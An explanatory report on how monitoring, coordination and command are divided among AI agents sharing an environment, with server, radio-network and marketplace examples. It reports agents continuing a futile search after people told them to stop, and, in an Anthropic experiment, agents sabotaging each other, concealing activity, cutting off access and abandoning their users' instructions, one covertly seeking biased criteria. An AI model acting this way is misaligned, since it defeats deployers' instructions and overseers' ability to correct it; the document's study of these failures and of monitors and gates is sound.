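# Dividing monitoring and control among AI agents that share an environment

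## What is being divided: observing, coordinating and commanding

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, taking it and observing the result. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and repair servers, and the agents in one workplace may come from several developers. When more than one agent can change the same system, somebody has to watch what they do, coordinate their actions to avoid conflicts, and stop an agent that is doing damage. Dividing monitoring and control means deciding which party does each job and giving that party the access and authority to do it.

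For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. But agents also interact without being deliberately connected, through the documents, calendars and codebases their users share.

### Agents, shared environments and interference

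Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote a report for the Australian government on agents built on large language models. In these agents, the model plans, and a layer of software around it, the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. Further software gives the model tools and memory. The harness matters for control because it can hold a proposed action until somebody approves it, regardless of the model's output.

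A shared environment is any system, digital or physical, that several agents can read and change. Agents that share one can affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies use a common chat and file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file named after it, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. They stopped only when a person stepped in.

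This is interference, meaning that one agent's action makes another's fail or become harmful, whether or not either intended it. In the AI Village it began with an error, but agents that work as designed can interfere too. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, simulated two agents that control the same diesel generators and batteries on an electricity network. In the evening hour they examined, the cost agent preferred to run the generators at their full 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries, to buy less high-priced power from the grid, while the resilience agent planned to leave the generators off and charge the batteries, to keep a reserve. Both plans are sensible, but a battery cannot charge and discharge at the same time. Besides opposed goals, Poudel and colleagues list competition for resources, partial information,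 fragmented authority and poor timing as sources of such conflicts.

Agents can break a shared limit through timing alone. Take an imaginary company with ten servers, at least eight of which must be working at all times. Three agents from three developers manage them. The cost agent removes idle servers, the reliability agent adds servers when load rises, and the patching agent takes servers out of service to install updates. One night, when all ten servers are working, the cost agent finds two of them idle and removes them. The patching agent, which checked the count just before the removal, then takes two others out for an update, leaving six. Either action alone would have respected the limit, and each agent acted correctly on the count it had read.

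The situation is close to ordinary practice. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running applications across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its guide for administrators and application owners, *Disruptions*, lists emptying a machine, whether for an upgrade or to shrink the cluster, among the routine actions carried out by people or their automation.

### The parties and their powers

Every agent in a shared environment has a developer, who builds it, a deployer, who puts it to work and is accountable for what it does, and an environment operator, who runs the system in which it acts. One organization may have more than one of these roles. The company with ten servers deploys all three agents and operates the environment, while the developers are outside firms. If the company instead rented its servers from a hosting firm that ran the patching agent, the hosting firm would be both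 the environment operator and the deployer of that agent.

Such splits leave each party with only part of the information. The Kubernetes guide describes cluster administrators and application owners as "separate roles with limited knowledge of each other". The administrator knows which machines need an upgrade, and the application owner knows how many copies of the application must keep running.

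Which party watches, coordinates or stops the agents depends on what each party can see and change, and does not follow automatically from who is the developer, deployer or operator.

| Role | What it can see | What it can change | On the ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Whatever its access covers, such as logs, messages and the state of the system | Nothing; it can report to people or send an agent a warning | A program that notices the falling count and messages the patching agent |
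| Coordinator | The actions that agents plan or request | The order, timing or allocation of those actions, by proposal or by binding decision | A scheduler that gives the patching agent an hour in which the cost agent removes nothing |
| Commander | Enough to know which agent to address | Whether an agent acts or stops | A manager who can withdraw the patching agent's access to the servers |
| Gate | One proposed action and the facts that its rule refers to | Whether that action takes effect | A check that rejects any removal that would leave fewer than eight servers |

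An observer and a commander may send an agent the same message, but only the commander can enforce it, for example by withdrawing the agent's credentials, ending its process or switching off its machine. The agent can ignore an observer's warning and carry on. A senior manager who types "stop" into a chat window but has no means of enforcing it is therefore an observer, regardless of rank.

Some coordinators only propose a timetable, which holds as long as the agents keep to it. Others make binding decisions, which need to be enforced by blocking, undoing or penalising actions that break the rules, regardless of what the agent chooses. A gate is the simplest form of enforcement because it acts before an action has any effect and doesn't need a person on duty.

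Real systems grant these powers separately, so a commander does not necessarily see everything that an observer sees. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, an agent that investigates and repairs faults on its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, a person with the Reader role can view the agent's conversations, its logs and the incidents it has handled, but cannot request an action, modify anything or even chat with the agent, so any warning has to go to a colleague. Customers can restrict the agent itself in much the same way. At the lower of the two permission levels that Microsoft offers, the agent can read and analyse the state of the servers, but any repair requires a user's approval and temporary use of that user's permissions.

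According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, permissions determine whether the agent can access a resource, and the run mode determines whether it must ask before acting. The agent must satisfy both. In review mode, it proposes an action, such as restarting an application, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. The approval step gives the administrator command over changes to the cloud infrastructure and little else. Even in review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without asking, unless the customer adds further controls.

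Kubernetes has a mechanism that does the opposite of the Reader, blocking actions while taking in very little information. An application owner can set a disruption budget, the minimum number of copies of the application that must stay available. When a tool asks to evict a copy from its machine, Kubernetes rejects the request if too few copies would remain. In the Kubernetes guide's example, three copies run on three machines and at least two must stay available. After an administrator empties one machine, an attempt to empty another stalls until the replacement copy is running. This check works without information about the administrator's reasons, such as upgrading the machines or cutting costs.

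According to the same guide, anyone who deletes copies directly, without an eviction request, bypasses the budget. A hardware failure also bypasses it, although the lost copy then counts against the number that may be down. A gate controls only the actions that pass through it, so anyone who relies on one has to make sure that agents have no other route, or at least do not use it.

In the ten-server example, a gate of this kind would have rejected the patching agent's request if it made a new count for each request and handled requests one at a time. It would not stop a cost agent and a reliability agent from repeatedly undoing each other's work with nine or ten servers running, because none of those actions breaks the rule.

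### How far one organisation's authority reaches

The company can assign these roles as it likes because it has authority over every agent on its servers. In many deployments, no single organization has that authority. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three situations according to the minimum governance that any two agents in the system share.

Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for cases where one organisation governs every agent, setting the agents' objectives and permissions and controlling the system in which they act. The imaginary company fits this description even though it built none of its agents. Where a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent, and the customer keeps its authority over the system as a whole. This authority can still fail in practice, because agents act faster than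 people can review their actions, and a commander who learns of an action an hour late has little control.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into one environment and accept common rules, called a participation agreement, as a condition of entry. The participants may write the agreement together, or a single party may set the terms, as Amazon does for the sellers whose pricing agents compete on its marketplace. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" for any unit with its own authority, even a single team. A company whose finance department runs the cost agent and whose security team runs the patching agent may therefore face the problems of federated governance internally.

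Open environments have no common authority. An agent on the public internet deals with other agents whose owners, aims and abilities its deployer cannot establish beforehand. Some participants may adopt the same voluntary standards, but nobody can require the others to. An organisation can also end up in an open environment without choosing to. For example, a customer-service agent designed for human customers is in one as soon as unknown customers start sending their own agents.

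With each step away from singular governance, an organisation loses some of its power to inspect and stop agents. To inspect an agent, it needs the agent's logs, settings and credentials. When agents from two organisations interact, each organisation holds these only for its own agents, and the records stay separate unless someone builds a way to combine them. An organisation can therefore have a complete view of its own agents and still miss a harmful pattern they are part of.

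Stopping an agent depends on controlling the machine, account or permission it uses. An organisation can shut down its own agent, but to stop anyone else's it has to ask the owner or invoke the agreement. It may not be able to reverse even its own agent's actions once they have reached another party. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if it were inside one company, but here the seller has a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed.

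The environment operator loses less than the participants do. A marketplace can suspend a seller's agent from trading even when it cannot read any of the agent's reasoning. Like the disruption budget, this arrangement gives strong control over what enters the environment but little information about why.

Open environments lack even an operator's view of the agents, because agents can interact without a platform between them. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to all of them, so a misbehaving agent can return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Without a known owner, there is nobody to ask for an explanation or to order a shutdown. The organisation can still limit what its own agents do and whom they deal with, but it can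 command little beyond that.

### What a designer has to decide

Whoever sets up such an arrangement has to answer three questions, all of which arise with the ten servers. The first is who does each job. The company could keep every role for itself, or leave some of the monitoring to the developers, who know their own agents best but may not see the other two.

Observing is not always enough, because an agent may not act on what it is told. A message that the count had fallen to eight might have reached the patching agent in time, and the agent might have waited. But the four agents in the AI Village kept searching for their list after hearing repeatedly that it did not exist.

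If the agents' actions need coordinating, the company could reserve hours for updates, give one agent precedence over another, have the agents negotiate, or leave them alone until a request would take the count below eight.

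## Finding where the agents can interfere with each other

Before choosing among these arrangements, the company needs to know which of its agents' actions can interfere with each other. It can find many of these conflicts in advance by listing what each agent reads, what it changes and which outcomes it affects, then looking for overlaps.

### Listing what each agent reads, changes and affects

For the ten servers, the list fits in a small table.

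| Agent | Reads | Changes | Outcomes it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | Load, number of working servers | Removes servers | Spending, spare capacity |
| Reliability agent | Load, number of working servers | Adds servers | Response times, spare capacity, spending |
| Patching agent | Number of working servers, software versions | Takes servers out of service and returns them | Security, spare capacity |

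All three agents read the number of working servers and can change it, so every pair overlaps. The table should include reads because an agent can spoil another's work by changing something the other only read. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) defines a task's "footprint" as everything the task reads and writes. Under the paper's definition, two tasks conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes.

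Their main example comes from Django, an open-source framework for building websites. One agent removes an outdated option from a core component, and three others then update the code that uses it, each in its own part of the codebase. But two of the agents also edit the same test file, and one edit silently replaces the other. The first agent also deletes a stored value that one of the later agents relies on in a debugging step. The agents run in the right order and each completes its task, but the combined code fails its tests because nobody had listed the later agent's use of that value.

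Mraz and colleagues ran this task with two Claude models, using a plan written by people. Agents working one at a time finished without errors. Running subtasks in parallel, in the order the plan required, cut the time by about 40% but produced conflicts of both sorts. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded with both models and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time. However, this was a single task, and the planner found the missing dependencies only after a failure.

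Such a list is hard to complete in advance for agents built on language models, because they decide which files to open and which tools to call as they work. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs, and assuming the agent has read all of it. The company can do that for agents whose harness it controls, but for another organisation's agents it has to rely on what that organisation declares.

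### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Mobile network operators face the same problem with control programs from different vendors. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry and research group, writes specifications for open versions of the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. The specifications let operators combine components from several suppliers and let outside developers supply xApps, programs that adjust the network's settings in cycles of between ten milliseconds and a second. An xApp is usually much narrower than an agent built on a language model, but it too acts on a system that other vendors' programs are changing.

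*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) summarises the three types of conflict between xApps that the O-RAN specification identifies. Direct conflicts involve decisions about the same setting. Indirect conflicts involve different settings that influence the same area of the network. Implicit conflicts arise in ways that are not obvious.

Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, give an example of a direct conflict in which one program assigns a user to a cell, the area served by one set of antennas, and another program immediately assigns the same user to a different cell. Only the later decision takes effect, and the first program may misjudge the effect of its own decision. If both programs keep reassigning the user, the user moves back and forth between the cells, which O-RAN Software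 Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) compares to ping-pong.

Adamczyk and Kliks give an example of an indirect conflict in which one program controls the tilt of an antenna and another controls an offset used to decide when a phone should change cells. Both settings move the boundary between the cells. As each program reacts to the other's changes, the boundary can swing back and forth.

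Implicit conflicts are harder to define. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, complain that the specification makes the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. In their example of an implicit conflict, a load-balancing program moves users from a crowded cell into neighbouring cells while an energy-saving program reduces those neighbours' transmission power. Many of the users who move then get a poor signal or lose their connection during the move.

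*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction exact by listing the settings each program changes and the outcomes it can affect. A conflict is direct if two programs' lists of settings overlap. It is indirect if the settings differ but the outcomes overlap or have a known link. It is implicit if neither the settings nor the outcomes overlap but the programs together still cause the network to miss a performance target, for example because they depend on the same queue.

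Under this definition, whether a conflict is implicit depends on how much the operator knows. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) similarly defines an implicit conflict as an observed effect that is missing from the known relations between settings and outcomes. On the ten servers, a burst of new machines might clog the store from which the patching agent downloads its updates. The company could not predict this from its table, but if somebody added the store to the table after the first incident, the company could anticipate the next one.

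The type of conflict also determines when an observer can detect it. Adamczyk and Kliks designed a detector that compares each new command with those still in effect. It reports a direct conflict if two commands address the same target and the same setting. To find indirect conflicts, it uses groups of settings that influence the same area of operation. The operator can enter these groups by hand, take them from a standard or learn them while the network runs. The detector can run both checks before the new command takes effect. It can't find implicit conflicts by comparing commands beforehand, so it waits for performance to fall and then searches recent commands for a likely cause.

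Testing the programs together would reveal some implicit conflicts earlier, but according to *ZODIAC* (2026), vendors rarely do this. A simulation accurate enough to cover every combination is expensive to build, and trying untested combinations on a live network could degrade the service. Even for known overlaps, the number of checks grows quickly. Wadud and colleagues calculate that 20 programs, each adjusting five shared settings, produce about 10,000 possible collisions to check in every control cycle. Three agents on ten servers form only three pairs, which a person can check by hand.

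### Two clashes on the ten servers

The cost agent and the reliability agent both change the number of servers the company runs. Suppose the cost agent removes a server whenever average use is below 60%, and the reliability agent adds one whenever it is above 60%. The current work would keep 5.6 servers fully busy, which is 56% use across ten servers, so the cost agent removes one. The remaining nine run at 62%, so the reliability agent adds one, and the count returns to ten.

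This direct conflict can continue for as long as demand stays the same, and the company pays for repeated starts and shutdowns that gain it nothing. Loops like this can also reduce performance. Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox tests in which a program that maximised throughput (the amount of data delivered per second) and another that saved energy cut throughput by half once their decisions began to oscillate.

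An agent can get into a similar loop with a person. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that marks a service as offline, working from old data, while a human operator marks it as online. An ordinary programming interface accepts both changes because each is a valid request from an authorised party.

In the night-time clash between the cost agent and the patching agent, each agent's check showed that eight servers would be left, but only six remained. The agents acted on different servers, so neither overwrote the other's changes.

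Database engineers call this fault write skew, which Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) described in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. In write skew, one transaction reads item x and writes item y, while another reads y and writes x, and the database accepts both even though each depends on a value that the other is about to change. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and defines the result as a broken rule that no transaction, acting on its own view, could have broken alone.

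One way to recognise the fault is to ask what would have happened if the agents had taken turns. If the cost agent had finished before the patching agent counted, the patching agent would have found eight servers and waited. The reverse order would also have left eight, so neither order ends with six. *CoAgent* (2026), which examines agents changing the same Kubernetes cluster, says that ideally, whatever any group of agents does at the same time should have the same result as if they had acted one after another in some order. Database researchers call this property serialisability.

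luminousmen's *Write Skew*, a blog post for programmers, warns that write skew can break any rule of the form "at least one" or "at most N" that a system enforces by counting first and writing in a separate step. Double-booked rooms and overdrawn accounts can happen the same way. The company could prevent the night-time clash by making agents reserve capacity before they act, but first it has to notice the risk, and a search for two agents editing the same server would miss it. The table exposes the risk, which is an indirect conflict in O-RAN terms, because it lists the count as something both agents read and affect.

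### Overlaps that do no harm

If the cost agent had removed one server that night and the patching agent had taken another out of service, eight would have remained and both agents would have done their jobs. A company that treated every overlap in the table as a conflict would also prevent harmless combinations like this one.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often such caution blocks harmless work. They tested sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and changed the system after an agent had read its state but before the agent acted. Only some of the changes made the action unsafe. For example, if an agent is about to promote a copy of some data to live use, a failed validation makes this unsafe, but a new entry in the audit record does not.

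Zheng and colleagues compared three checks in scripted tests on a PostgreSQL database. The first stopped an action if anything at all had changed, and it blocked every harmless case. The second stopped an action only if the record the agent had read now had a newer version, and it still blocked 80% of the harmless cases. The third retested the actual safety conditions at the moment of writing, and it blocked no harmless cases. All three prevented every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. But when the researchers added five hazards outside those conditions, all five got past the third check. A check this precise depends on knowing what makes an action unsafe, so it fails on the dependencies that make a conflict implicit.

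Some agents can even share control of one setting indefinitely without harm. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible for agents that control a radio network. It models an agent as a controller with a target *r* and a tolerance *δ* for each performance measure the agent monitors. The agent does nothing while the measure is between *r* − *δ* and *r* + *δ*, and changes the setting to bring the measure back when it leaves that range.

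Agents that control the same setting are compatible if, for every measure, at least one value falls within the range of every agent that monitors it. In other words, the highest of their lower bounds must not exceed the lowest of their upper bounds. For two agents that monitor one measure, the condition becomes

|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ *δ*₁ + *δ*₂

so the targets may be no further apart than the sum of the tolerances. Zolghadr and colleagues also prove that a whole group is compatible if every pair in it passes this test on every measure the pair has in common. Ten agents that monitor the same measure therefore need 45 comparisons, however complicated their interactions look.

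The researchers tested the condition in a simulated single-cell network. One agent tried to maximise throughput and the other to save energy. Both monitored throughput and controlled the share of radio capacity in use, which had six possible levels. Each agent tolerated throughput within 10 megabits per second of its target, so the theory predicted that the agents would become incompatible once their targets were more than 20 megabits per second apart. The researchers measured how far throughput strayed outside each agent's range, as a percentage of the nearest limit, and averaged the result over time and across both agents.

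Up to a separation of 17, the agents shared control with an average violation below 0.2%. Between 18 and 20, a narrow range of throughputs was still acceptable to both, but none of the six levels produced a throughput in that range, so the violation rose to about 5.8%. Beyond 20, no such range existed. Zolghadr and colleagues' policy then gives priority to one agent, here the energy saver, and the violation reached about 26% at a separation of 25.

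Giving one agent priority from the start has its own drawback when the agents are compatible. In another simulation, the shared range ran from 37 to 52 megabits per second, and each user generated one megabit per second of traffic. With 30 users or fewer, traffic was too low to reach that range, and every method did badly. With 50 users, shared control reduced the violation to about 0.2%, while a fixed priority left it at about 4% because it suppressed an agent whose actions would have been harmless.

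The same arithmetic explains the loop on the ten servers. The cost agent accepts any use from 60% to 100%, which is a target of 80 with a tolerance of 20. The reliability agent accepts anything from zero to 60%, which is a target of 30 with a tolerance of 30. The targets are 50 points apart and the tolerances add up to 50, so the agents just pass the test, but 60% is the only value they both accept. Running the current work at 60% would take 9.33 servers, so no whole number of servers satisfies both agents. If demand fell to 5.4 servers' worth of work, nine servers would run at exactly 60% and both agents would stop. Lowering the cost agent's minimum or raising the reliability agent's maximum would widen the range they both accept.

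The test is less useful for the night-time clash. The agents' objectives are compatible, because the company can have its updates and its savings and still keep eight servers as long as the agents don't act at the same moment. The problem is the timing of their counts, which the condition leaves out. Zolghadr and colleagues tested only direct conflicts, with two agents and one measure, and left indirect and implicit conflicts to future work.

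### When the instructions themselves are incompatible

Sometimes no state of the system can satisfy every agent because the people who deployed them asked for conflicting things. Li and colleagues call this objective incompatibility and note that an operator cannot remove it by reassigning the programs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment on how language-model agents behave in this situation, inspired by behaviour the company saw in real deployments.

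In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines. It told all three to migrate the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but assigned each a different target language. At the start, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed the agents for four hours.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, when they were only carrying out their instructions. The agents began to sabotage each other's work, conceal their own activity and cut off each other's access. Sometimes they realised their mistake, and in many of those episodes they apologised in shared files, removed the harmful code and asked a person to step in.

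Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one refused to continue; in a truce that all three accepted; or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

The 98% figure is based on how episodes ended, and some of the truces followed a fight. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one side first won by force, and the agents reversed this before reaching an agreement. A truce could also leave a deployer without the result it had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral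 to the others but favour Rust. The three deployers might have preferred another outcome. With a list of who was changing what, they would have known before the start that one program had three target languages.

All the agents in an episode were copies of the same model, so the experiment does not test how agents from different developers would treat each other. Two copies of Mythos 5 may recognise each other's reasoning, or settle on the same kind of truce, more easily than Mythos 5 and another company's agent would. The agents also always started without knowing about each other, so the experiment does not show how much of the fighting they would have avoided if they had known about the other tasks.

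Similarity between agents can also cause trouble. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

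The agents in that run exhausted the system just by asking to use it. They didn't need to disagree about any setting, and no single request would have looked like a conflict. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. But three agents from three developers can still query the same monitoring service whenever load changes, so the company's table should also list the capacity each agent uses by checking and asking.

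## Deciding who observes, who coordinates and who commands

The table of overlaps shows the company which of its agents' actions need monitoring or coordinating. The company still has to decide who will do each job, and the best choice for one may be a poor choice for another. For example, a company can usually stop its own agent within seconds, but it may be the last to notice that the agent is obstructing someone else.

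### Who could hold each role

The deployer is the obvious party to observe and command its own agents because it already has the access needed for both. But it also wants its agents to do well, sometimes at other people's expense. Reid and colleagues want the common rules to make monitoring compulsory for every deployer because, when pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, their deployers usually gain while consumers pay more.

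A developer that hosts the model behind an agent could also stop the agent by withdrawing the service. The developer would know a lot about that agent but little about the others on the same servers.

The organisations that share an environment could hold a role jointly. If they pool their records, they can see patterns that none of them sees alone. But they have to agree before they can act, and each has an interest in decisions that favour its own agents. Such a committee can decide in advance how many servers must stay up, but it is too slow to decide, in the middle of the night, whether the patching agent may take another one offline.

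The environment operator can make that decision in milliseconds, because the agents act through its systems. But it has a conflict of interest if it runs its own agents. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that introduces its own agents as one more participant, but the platform would also control the gate that its competitors' agents have to pass.

An outside body, such as an arbitrator or auditor, has less at stake than the others, but it sees only the records they hand over and works at human speed. Some outside bodies could be automatic. Reid and colleagues mention Project NANDA at MIT, which is assembling a registry that scores agents on matters such as accuracy and past incidents. Because the scores come from agents' reports about each other, those agents could inflate or poison them, and no operator would be responsible for the result.

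Liability is hard to assign when agents interfere with each other, because both deployers may be able to show that their agent did its job correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree beforehand on how to resolve such disputes, so that two equally good claims don't block recovery.

| Holder | What it can see | How fast it can act | Conflict of interest | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
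| Deployer | Its own agents in full, other agents hardly at all | At once, on its own agents | Gains when its agents win at others' expense | Answers for its own agents |
| Participants jointly | Whatever they agree to pool | Slowly, except through rules made beforehand | Each favours its own agents | Divided by their agreement |
| Environment operator | Actions that pass through its systems, but few of the reasons | At once, by blocking or suspending | Strong if it also runs agents | Depends on terms that it may write itself |
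| Outside body | Records that others hand over | At human speed | Small, unless one participant pays it | Depends on its mandate |

### Three layers of control

Reid and colleagues divide control into three layers for environments that several organisations share. Deployers govern their own agents, for example by limiting permissions or requiring human approval for large purchases. An agreement binds the organisations to common duties, such as reporting incidents and meeting standards of conduct, and allocates liability between them. The infrastructure through which the agents interact enforces common rules automatically.

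Reid and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that shares a fixed daily allowance for a software service. Each agent works faster by using the service freely, so together they exhaust the allowance early and all of them stall, including those that used little. If one deployer restrained its own agent, the other agents would use what it left. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not work here. The agreement has to set the limits, and the infrastructure has to apply them through quotas, prices or an automatic slowdown.

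The layers also make up for each other's limits. An operator cannot read the logs of agents that belong to other firms, but the agreement can oblige those firms to share monitoring data with the operator. An automatic check can require every message to have a "deadline" field, but two agents may still understand the word differently, so the participants have to define it in their agreement. On the ten servers, somebody has to decide whether a machine that is restarting after an update counts as working. If the patching agent counts it as working and the gate doesn't, the agent will plan updates that the gate keeps rejecting.

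In an open environment, a deployer can count only on the controls over its own agents. Reid and colleagues offer the three layers as an analytical framework. The case for the layers rests on argument, and it is strongest where each participant gains by breaking a rule it wants the others to keep.

### Roles on the ten servers

The allocation for the ten servers depends on who runs them. The table compares the original arrangement with one where the company rents the servers from a hosting firm that also runs the patching agent.

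| Job | The company runs the servers | The hosting firm runs the servers and the patching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe each agent | The company | The company for the cost and reliability agents, the hosting firm for the patching agent |
| Observe the number of working servers | The company | The hosting firm, which gives the company a live count |
| Coordinate removals and updates | A scheduler that the company controls | A timetable that both firms accept in their contract |
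| Reject actions that would leave fewer than eight servers | A gate in the company's server-management system | A gate in the hosting firm's system, which also applies to its own agent |
| Order an agent to stop | The company's engineer on duty, for all three agents | Each firm for its own agents; the hosting firm can also block the company's agents |
| Answer for an outage | The company | Whichever firm the contract names for each cause |

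If the company rents its hosting, it can no longer stop the patching agent, even though an outage would hurt its own customers first. It needs the hosting firm to promise that someone will answer at night. More importantly, it needs the gate to apply to the hosting firm's own agent, because that firm may care more about finishing its updates on time than about preserving the company's spare capacity.

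### Separating the roles or joining them

In both arrangements, the same party could observe and command, or different parties could do each job. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes separating the two. Agents called sentinels monitor the messages in a conversation between agents from different vendors. They report suspicious messages to a coordinator agent, which sets the security policy and decides whether to revoke an agent's access or quarantine it.

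What a sentinel can do by itself depends on its position. As a listener, it receives a copy of every message and can only raise an alert after delivery. As a proxy, it sits between the agents and can block messages. Only the coordinator can remove an agent from the conversation.

Gosmar and Dahl tested a listener on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks such as hidden instructions or attempts to extract data. The best version used a language model, Gemma 4 12B, to inspect each message. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.86 out of 1. Fixed rules alone scored 0.38. The model raised false alarms on about 55 of the 500 harmless messages (11%). Combined with its F1 score, this implies that it missed about 80 attacks.

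These numbers are a good reason to have somebody check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose one message in a hundred were an attack, which would still be a high rate for a working system. With the same error rates, 1,000 messages would produce about eight correct alarms and 109 false ones. A sentinel that quarantined the sender at every alarm would mostly be quarantining innocent agents.

The test covered only detection, so it does not show whether the coordinator makes good quarantine decisions. It also included no cases where properly behaving agents interfered with each other. On the night the ten servers fell to six, neither agent sent a suspicious message, so a sentinel that read only messages would have had nothing to report.

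Separating the roles adds little delay if programs hold both, but a long one if a decision has to wait for a person. Gosmar and Dahl cite measurements in which passing a message from one agent to the next took about 7 milliseconds. In their own test, on a laptop, inspection by a language model took several seconds per message, while fixed rules took less than a millisecond.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) separated the roles more sharply. They told four agents to defeat the final enemy in the video game Minecraft, a dragon. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the game's records and published a live report. Its instructions allowed it to intervene if the environment failed, for instance if a tool broke, but never to interfere with the players' strategy. The researchers followed the run on a dashboard and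 could pause or stop it at any time.

The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The Observer reported no cheating, and the researchers never had cause to intervene. The run shows that four agents could finish a long task together while an observer left them alone, but not that the Observer would have caught serious misconduct or that the researchers would have stopped it in time, because neither was tested. It was also a single run, and the Observer used the same model as the players, so it may have shared their blind spots.

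The players did some of the observing themselves. One second after burning to death, a player named janesick announced that it was returning with twelve units of a rare material. Another player, gyldenia, pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Participants who depend on a claim have good reason to check it, at least when they share a goal.

When the same party observes and commands, no handover is needed and the decision-maker sees the evidence first-hand, but nobody else checks a mistaken observation before it becomes an order. For the ten servers, a sensible compromise is to let a program both count and block, because a false rejection causes only a short delay, and to leave the decision to shut down an agent to a person who did not raise the alarm.

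### One coordinator or a group of peers

The company could appoint one coordinator, let the agents arrange their work among themselves, or choose something in between. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats the choice as a scale from zero, where a central controller makes all the decisions about how to divide the work, to one, where the controller leaves those decisions to the agents.

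Supporters of central coordination say it keeps the plan consistent and reduces messages. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) adds that a central coordinator suits systems in which people need to see and control what happens. Supporters of peer coordination point to the delays a central agent can cause. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents take jobs from a common queue, see what the others are doing, and build on or correct earlier findings.

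The number of messages matters less for a small group. If every agent has to talk to every other, three agents need three channels, the same number they would need to talk to a coordinator. Twenty agents would need 190 channels among themselves but only 20 to a coordinator.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of up to five agents on programming projects of twenty subtasks each. The researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand in some teams and let the agents in others choose their own while exchanging messages. The median team with assigned subtasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. The median self-organising team was slower than a single agent, working at 0.88 times its speed.

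The self-organising agents interfered with each other by editing the same file at once, replacing a teammate's earlier work, or starting a subtask before the work it depended on was ready. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. But they coped better with a slow teammate, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished jobs. Their slowest agent typically finished 1.42 seconds later than average, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with assigned work.

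This is the most relevant evidence for central coordination because it measures interference directly. But the researchers knew every dependency between the subtasks before they assigned them, and a real coordinator often won't know them all. In the Django task, even a plan written by people left out dependencies that later broke the code. The assigned teams also had no live coordinator that could make mistakes or fail.

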